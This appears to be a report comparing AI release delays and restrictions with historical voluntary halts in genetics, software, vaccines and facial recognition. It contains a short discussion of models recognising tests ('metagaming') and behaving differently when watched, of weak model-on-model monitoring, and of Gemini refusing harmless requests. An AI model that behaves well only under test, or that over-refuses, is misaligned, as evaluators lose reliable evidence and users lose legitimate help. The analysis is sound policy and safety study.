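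Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

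OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the progress of those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the estimate holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

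Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, as a start that others could improve. They think a third party could easily build a shared test, so that companies would no longer each measure themselves on their own private code. They also want to restrict the discovery of better training methods, because a company could otherwise stockpile them and advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. Pachocki did not say who would enforce the limit. Even a well-enforced limit would not establish that any particular model was safe, though it would give developers time to make models safer.

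### What a clean test leaves open

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, since one bad result is enough, but it cannot establish that the model is safe. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 failures daily. To support a rate of one in a billion by testing alone, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

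The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's researchers use the term metagaming for reasoning about tests or oversight outside the task. OpenAI does not consider this harmful in itself, but a model must be able to do it before it can evade monitoring, and it may not always appear in the written reasoning. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested affects how they behave. If a model recognised nine-tenths of those 3,000 trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 300 would be evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The tester could then rule out only a failure rate above one in 100.

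Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, once a popular test for language models, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, according to Understanding AI, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% by 2025. When the best models all score near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a model that has just reached a dangerous level from one far beyond it.

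Defenders of release reply that no industry offers zero risk. Amodei wrote in November that developers can never reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from parts they understand, rather than by flying a prototype for a billion hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

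That answers anyone who demands proof of perfect safety, but AI developers cannot yet do the equivalent calculation. They do not know the failure rates of a model's parts, and their backups are often not independent. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, both may make the same mistake.

Medicine is a closer comparison. A trial with a few thousand patients can miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000, so regulators approve a drug when its known benefits outweigh the remaining doubt, then keep monitoring it. But a drug has the same effect on a patient inside a trial as outside it, whereas a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful. A developer can similarly withdraw a model it serves from its own computers, but it can't recall open weights once others have downloaded them, so open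 weights call for stronger evidence before release.

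## AI products that companies delayed, restricted or withdrew

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after users taught it to post offensive messages. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model before anyone had misused it. Companies have since delayed or restricted several other AI products. In most of these cases the company kept training new models, so the examples are better evidence about halting releases than about pausing training.

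### GPT-2 (2019)

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short opening for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI explained that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation or spam. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no condition for releasing the full model.

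In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a plan to publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and share the unreleased ones with selected researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the stages. The last stage came on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
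|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

Researchers at four institutions used the time to study what the model could do. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Someone had hand-picked some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

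OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company considered this rate too low for the detector to be used alone, and estimated that a usable one might need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that mistook 5% of human writing for machine output would wrongly flag 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine articles.

These results gave OpenAI several reasons to keep waiting. It released the full model anyway, partly because its text was only slightly more convincing than that of the half-size version, which was already public. Readers in another Cornell survey gave the two models' texts credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively. OpenAI had also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but nobody building anything. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal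 group. OpenAI had spent the nine months measuring the danger and did not report fixing anything in the model.

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. It argues that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. The team also rebuilt the training data, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

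Another student, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, trained a version of GPT-2 in about a week, as he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Leahy later signed the 2023 open letter as head of Conjecture.

Other laboratories were also divided over whether to withhold models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of a model similar to GPT-2, and the software company Hugging Face withheld some of its own, but Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so delaying it any longer could have prevented very little misuse. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

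MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions in August. Cohen thought the delay had slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of something so easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Others called the affair a publicity stunt. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, which led to many stories about an AI too dangerous to release.

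The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to settle, because a laboratory that wants to start a debate about publication also needs publicity. OpenAI did lose very little by waiting. It eventually released GPT-2 for free, so the delay lost it no sales, and the decision to wait made the small laboratory famous.

### Recall (2024)

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due to go on sale on 18 June. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the contents searchable, so that users can find a web page or slide they half remember. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), Microsoft had done little or no testing with outsiders because it wanted a surprise on launch day.

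The security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an ordinary database on the PC, so malicious software could steal a record of almost everything a person had read or typed by copying a single file. Willison (2024) relayed the findings on 1 June. When Beaumont tried a common data-stealing program, Microsoft's security software recognised it but reacted too late to stop it.

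On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the search database and required users to prove their identity before opening it. Microsoft still intended to ship Recall with the new PCs. Six days later, in an addition to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), it postponed the general preview and promised Recall to volunteer testers "in the coming weeks". Recall had to meet Microsoft's own "high standards for quality and security" before a wider launch.

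Microsoft postponed the test of Recall to October 2024, GeekWire reported, and then missed that date as well. Volunteers first received Recall on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Other customers received it on 25 April 2025, ten months late, and Microsoft planned to bring it to Europe later that year.

Microsoft used the delay to redesign how Recall stores data. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a system that encrypts the pictures and the search index and ties the encryption keys to a security chip. Recall decrypts the data inside an enclave, an isolated area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. A Microsoft team spent months trying to break in, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same. Microsoft also began letting users remove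 Recall altogether.

Criticism continued after the redesign. In March 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed Microsoft a tool that extracts Recall's contents after the enclave has decrypted them for the user (OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026)). The tool needs no administrator rights. Hagenah compared the design to a titanium vault door set in a plasterboard wall. Microsoft replied that the tool works within Recall's documented design and needs access to the computer as the logged-in user (iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*).

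Software running under a user's account can often read what that user reads, which supports Microsoft's position. But in 2024 the company had also told customers that the new design would restrict malware trying to "ride along" when the user signs in, and Hagenah's tool does something close to that. During the delay, Microsoft fixed the unprotected database that Beaumont found, but it only partly solved the harder problem of restricting such malware.

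The delay seems to have done Microsoft little harm. Copilot+ PCs went on sale without Recall and made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the United States in the last quarter of 2024, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Microsoft was competing mainly on other features, and in that announcement it compared the PCs' speed with that of Apple's MacBook Air. A company that can sell the rest of a product has much less reason to rush one part of it than a company whose model is the whole product.

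### Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it feared that attackers could use the model's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that in a few weeks of testing the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic expected other developers' models to acquire the same ability soon.

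These claims were easier to check than most companies' descriptions of their own models. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD and video flaws, and a set of flaws in Linux, to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code it could later use to prove it had known of the flaw, without revealing the flaw beforehand.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By June about 150 organisations had received the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). The US government was among those with access, according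 to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it wanted to sell models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to test the safeguards first on a less capable model. The restriction therefore had a condition for ending, although Anthropic would decide when it had met that condition.

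Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that pass risky requests to an older and weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the filters act in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Selected defenders received Mythos 5, the same model without some of the filters.

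The US government forced both models offline later that month. Anthropic understood that this was because of a reported way around one model's safeguards. The company had made those safeguards its condition for a general release, so the report cast doubt on whether nine weeks had been enough.

Nine weeks was also a short time for defenders, since Anthropic had written in April that securing the world's software might take years. Its condition for lifting the restriction concerned the filters on its own product, so it could lift the restriction no matter how many flaws remained in other software. Even so, maintainers fixed flaws in those weeks that a complete halt would probably have left open.

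Rivals caught up quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so Anthropic's head start had lasted about four months at most.

The company kept offering separate restricted and public versions after the emergency ended. In September it again offered one model in two forms, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals. Restricted access had started as a temporary research preview, but by then it was a regular way of selling dangerous abilities to approved customers.

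Anthropic lost some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but it also benefited. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. In June, Amodei used Mythos Preview as his leading example when he argued that governments should be able to block releases.

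### Muse (2026)

Meta's delay of Muse, its personal AI agent, is the hardest of the four main cases to assess. Mark Zuckerberg disclosed it on X in September 2026 while arguing against a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that Meta had held Muse back for several months to work on safety and security, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

In the longer quotations in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), Zuckerberg called the delay "part of our day-to-day work" and said he was proud of the security foundations Meta had built. He did not name a fault that caused the delay or a test that Muse had to pass before release. He also gave no dates, so outsiders cannot tell which rival products came out during the delay.

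Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's AI laboratory already uses outside testers "in several areas", but he did not say whether they had tested Muse. Large software projects often run months late for ordinary reasons, and his account does not show how much of the delay was due to safety. Meta could settle the question by publishing the original release date, the faults its engineers found and the test results after the repairs.

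### Shorter cases

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back and used it for safety research, because it did not want to speed up the AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. In March 2023, Anthropic said it was releasing Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. It did not present the release as the result of a completed safety test.

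Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It first offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, and the company could no longer control the rest of the release. Solaiman concludes from this that a staged release needs protection against leaks.

Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launch. Users had posted historically inaccurate results, such as racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The rest of Gemini stayed available. Google began restoring the feature six months later,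 using a new image model and starting with paying subscribers.

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time. He wanted more safety tests, and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back after publishing them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its large model, Kimi K2, the same week. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, less than four weeks later. Before the release, OpenAI had retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold.

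OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was about as short. Its September halt applied to training and not to any product.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | Release of the larger versions | Almost 9 months | Little sign of misuse, and copies by others |
| First Claude, 2022 | Fear of speeding up the race | Any public release | About a year | Rivals' models had caught up |
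| Gemini, 2024 | Users' complaints | Images of people | 6 months | A new image model |
| Recall, 2024 | An outside researcher's findings | One feature of a new PC | 10 months | A redesign and security tests |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights that nobody can recall | Publication of the weights | Under 4 weeks after the second postponement | More safety tests |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking ability found in the company's own tests | General sale | 9 weeks, until a similar model went on sale | New filters |
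| Muse, 2026 | Unspecified safety and security work | Release of the agent | "Several months" | Not disclosed |

The delays led to clear repairs when someone could identify a specific fault. Beaumont showed Microsoft which file a thief would copy, and its engineers then protected that file. Google knew which pictures had gone wrong. GPT-2 had no comparable fault, because its ability to write convincing prose was both its purpose and the source of the danger. OpenAI could study how people might abuse that ability but could not remove it without making the model useless. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty with Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it.

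Microsoft and Google acted only after public embarrassment. Ordinary users or an outside researcher with a PC could see the faults in their products, and a few more weeks of outside testing might have caught those faults before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic held back GPT-2, the first Claude, gpt-oss and Mythos Preview before any known harm. They feared misuse by strangers or a faster race, neither of which a company can easily reverse after release. If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta also acted before any public failure.

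A delay made before any harm occurs is hard to evaluate, because nobody can observe whether it prevented any. Little misuse of GPT-2 came to light after its release, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. The students' version offers a rough check, because it made a similar model public more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, although OpenAI could monitor only part of what people did with it.

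Holding back the first Claude may have been the most expensive of these decisions. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world while Anthropic's model was still unreleased. Nobody knows how Claude would have done if Anthropic had released it first. The other delays cost less or were shorter. Microsoft still sold its PCs, Google still offered the rest of Gemini, and Anthropic sold its older models throughout the nine weeks of the Mythos restriction.

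The list is also incomplete in a way that makes the companies look better. A company has to explain why it withdrew a product, because customers notice, but it can delay an unannounced product without telling anyone. It often has good reason to keep quiet, since rivals would learn about its schedule and customers about the product's faults. Companies that do speak up usually have a purpose. OpenAI wanted a debate about publishing research, Anthropic needed defenders to start repairing software, and Zuckerberg was arguing against his rivals' proposal. Altman mentioned the months of safety work on GPT-4 when he was answering calls for a pause. The public record therefore contains many delays that make a company look careful and some failures too visible to hide. It seldom includes products that a company released on schedule despite warnings from its staff, because the public learns of those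 only through leaks.

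## Voluntary halts in genetics, software, vaccines and facial recognition

The AI companies that held products back each acted alone. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to stop certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows every biologist complied. Since then Microsoft, the makers of covid-19 vaccines and the sellers of facial recognition have held back their own work or products, with mixed results.

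### Recombinant DNA, 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined together from different sources by scientists. Talbot describes the usual procedure in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A researcher takes plasmids, which are small loops of DNA, out of bacteria, cuts them open with an enzyme and mixes them with pieces of DNA from another species. Some plasmids take up a foreign piece, and the researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA whenever they divide. Less than a thousandth of such a bacterium's DNA is foreign, but in the early 1970s nobody knew how the altered bacteria would behave outside a laboratory.

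Concern began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. He wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and put off the *E. coli* step (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 new enzymes had made it much easier to join DNA. Researchers at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

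In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They wanted researchers to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted to acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

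The signatories gave two versions of the condition for ending the halt. Near the beginning of their letter, they wanted it to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. By the end of the letter, they asked only for attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the halt a review date despite its loose ending condition.

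Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just shown how to splice plasmids, signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and so gave up experiments they were among the best placed to do. By contrast, most of the executives who signed the 2023 letter on AI were asking other companies to stop.

Berg and another organiser, Maxine Singer, later wrote that scientists had "universally observed" the moratorium (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*). Both had an interest in the moratorium's reputation, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a federal bioethics commission, also found no violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone could have broken the halt in secret. They would have gained little, because scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, which would have exposed the violation.

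### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the research. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that could follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves.

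The organisers wrote a statement overnight. In the morning Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, asked for a vote on whether work should go on with safeguards because "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. Four or five people voted against the final statement. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter that started the halt. Watson now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions proposed, and Cohen objected to approving wording he had not seen.

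The scientists restarted most of the recombinant DNA work because they had agreed on ways to contain it, although they still did not know how dangerous the experiments were. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and sorted experiments into four levels.

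| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with little expected danger | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
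| Moderate | Putting unidentified DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. Growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product was also off limits.

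The conference's main new idea was to use the weakened bacteria. Walls and air filters only make escape less likely, but researchers could breed bacteria that would die if they got out. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 lets bacteria escape, and one escape in 1,000 involves bacteria that can survive outside. If the two failures are independent, only one experiment in a million releases bacteria that survive. Berg and colleagues expected the real improvement to be many orders of magnitude, and allowed scientists to relax some physical precautions as the bacteria improved. They also wanted every strain rigorously tested before anyone relied on it.

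The day after the conference, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH (1976). They defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They also defined three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, researchers altered the strain to make it, for example, vulnerable to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to send NIH data on how well it survived.

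### Why biologists complied

Scientists first observed the halt because many of them thought the danger was real. According to Cook-Deegan, they soon also observed it because a breach could destroy public trust and put the research at risk. They were also a small group of specialists who met at the same conferences and judged each other's papers and grant applications.

Most of them depended on public money too. The 1976 guidelines were not law, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could enforce them on any researcher it funded, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. The other main public funders, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, also adopted them. Private companies were exempt, though many voluntarily submitted information about their work to NIH. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached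 a vote of the full House or Senate.

Three later cases show how much a funder could do:

- In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. The public heard about the breach in September, from a reporter at the journal *Science*.
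- At Harvard, Charles Thomas had his recombinant DNA grants suspended for five months because NIH had no formal agreement on file. Investigators found that his laboratory had kept to the guidelines.
- Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, in deliberate violation of the rules. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

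Ullrich's case also shows how competition strained the rules. Laboratories were racing to clone the first mammalian gene, and a second researcher at the same university made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have tolerated much heavier rules. He compares them to racing drivers, who will hold their places briefly after a warning but would not accept permanently limited engines.

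### What the halt cost and whether it was needed

The full halt lasted about seven months, but the strict rules that replaced it stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978. Under them, researchers had to find or build special laboratories, and some experiments had to wait for bacteria that nobody had yet developed. The halt also drew public attention that the organisers could not control. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A citizens' board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony, then recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with a few additions.

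In 1977 Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

The feared diseases never appeared. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered most containment levels the following year and exempted some experiments entirely. Katja Grace investigated the episode as a possible model for AI. MIRI's summary of her conclusions, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), says the dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", though experts disagree about whether scientists could have known that at the time. It also says that laboratory safety appears to have improved and that the conference plausibly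 averted regulation.

Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a profession can stop together and restart in an orderly way, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. In 1974, however, the scientists could not have known they were safe, and they wrote rules that could be loosened as they learned more. Berg and Singer contrast this with regulations that stay in force long after people know the risk is small.

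Critics have also objected to who made the decision. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say. Fifty years later, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' independence at first but eventually leads to distrust. The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, partly for lack of time. Berg considered this necessary because the planned experiments raised an immediate safety question, while the other uses were still far off.

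### Microsoft's security stop, 2002

Microsoft is a closer parallel to a single AI company pausing training. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in its software and disrupted businesses around the world. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called trustworthy computing. He told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

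The following month the Windows division stopped most new development, though Windows stayed on sale throughout. About 8,500 people took security training, worked out how someone might attack each part of the system, and searched existing code for flaws. Microsoft had expected this to take a month, but Gates told customers that July that it had taken nearly two and cost more than $100 million.

Compliance was simple, since the staff worked for the company that gave the order. The condition for ending the halt was weaker, because Microsoft set the length itself, extended it when the work proved larger than expected, and had no outsider check the result. The company could also afford to stop. Its revenue that year was about $28 billion, so the halt's $100 million cost was less than two days' sales. Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and few customers were going to switch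 to a rival over a two-month delay to the next version.

Windows Server 2003, the first major release to benefit from the whole effort, needed less than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000 had, by Microsoft's count. Part of the improvement probably came from shipping the product with more features switched off, a change made for security. But the reviewers missed important flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a fault in older versions of Windows that was also present in Windows Server 2003. Microsoft made security reviews a compulsory part of development in 2004, which suggests its managers did not think a single halt was enough.

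### The vaccine makers' pledge, 2020

In August 2020 Russia approved a covid-19 vaccine before completing a large trial. President Trump was suggesting that an American vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared that political pressure would determine its timing. On 8 September the heads of nine companies promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a large, final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The nine were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

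The pledge halted release until an unusually clear condition was met. Before anyone saw the trial results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set a minimum efficacy of 50%, and it also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 44,000 people, half received the vaccine and half a placebo. When 170 participants had fallen ill with covid-19, 162 of them were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

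Two companies paused their trials that autumn. AstraZeneca paused in early September after a British volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. Its British trial resumed within a week, but its American trial resumed only on 23 October. Johnson & Johnson paused for about eleven days in October because a participant fell ill. Both companies were following ordinary trial rules, under which independent experts review serious illnesses, rather than acting on the pledge. The pauses still showed that the companies would accept a delay during a race worth billions of dollars.

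The pledge probably added very little delay, since drug law already required companies to satisfy a regulator. It mainly protected them from pressure to ask for an exception, and reassured people who might have refused a rushed vaccine. Waiting for the trial evidence left people unprotected for longer. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December, when covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The companies shortened the wait by manufacturing doses before they had results, so that deliveries could begin within days of authorisation. Developers in Russia and China did not sign, but they also needed the FDA's agreement to sell in the United States, so the signatories were not giving up that market to them.

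### Facial recognition, 2020

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a collection of known faces. Researchers had warned for years that such products made more errors with dark-skinned people, especially women. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police racism put pressure on the companies that sold them. Three responded within four days of one another:

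- On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition.
- On 10 June Amazon stopped police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year, in the hope that Congress would pass rules in that time. It made an exception for groups that search for missing or trafficked people.
- On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

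Only IBM left the facial recognition business. Amazon paused for a year and Microsoft until a law was passed, but both were waiting for Congress, which neither could force to act. Congress had not passed a law when Amazon's year ended, so Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. The companies had not proposed an accuracy test that would let them resume, probably because accuracy was only part of the complaint. Even a system that made no mistakes would have helped police follow people who had done nothing wrong.

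The companies gave up little by withdrawing. Microsoft had no sales to American police departments, and IBM was a minor supplier. Specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI went on selling to police. In January 2020 Detroit officers had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a search with software built on algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. None of the three companies that withdrew had supplied it, so an earlier withdrawal would not have prevented the arrest. San Francisco had taken a more effective approach in 2019, when it banned its own police from using the technology, whichever company sold it.

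### The conditions for success and which of them AI has

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Windows | Covid-19 vaccines | Facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A small field | One company | Nine signatories | No, many vendors | A few leaders, with others close behind |
| Clear test for resuming | Partly: agreed containment | No | Yes | No, a law outside their control | Not yet |
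| Common funder or regulator | Yes, mainly NIH | One employer | Yes, in each market | No | No |
| Rivals also stopped | Yes | No, but they posed little threat | Most Western rivals | No | No |

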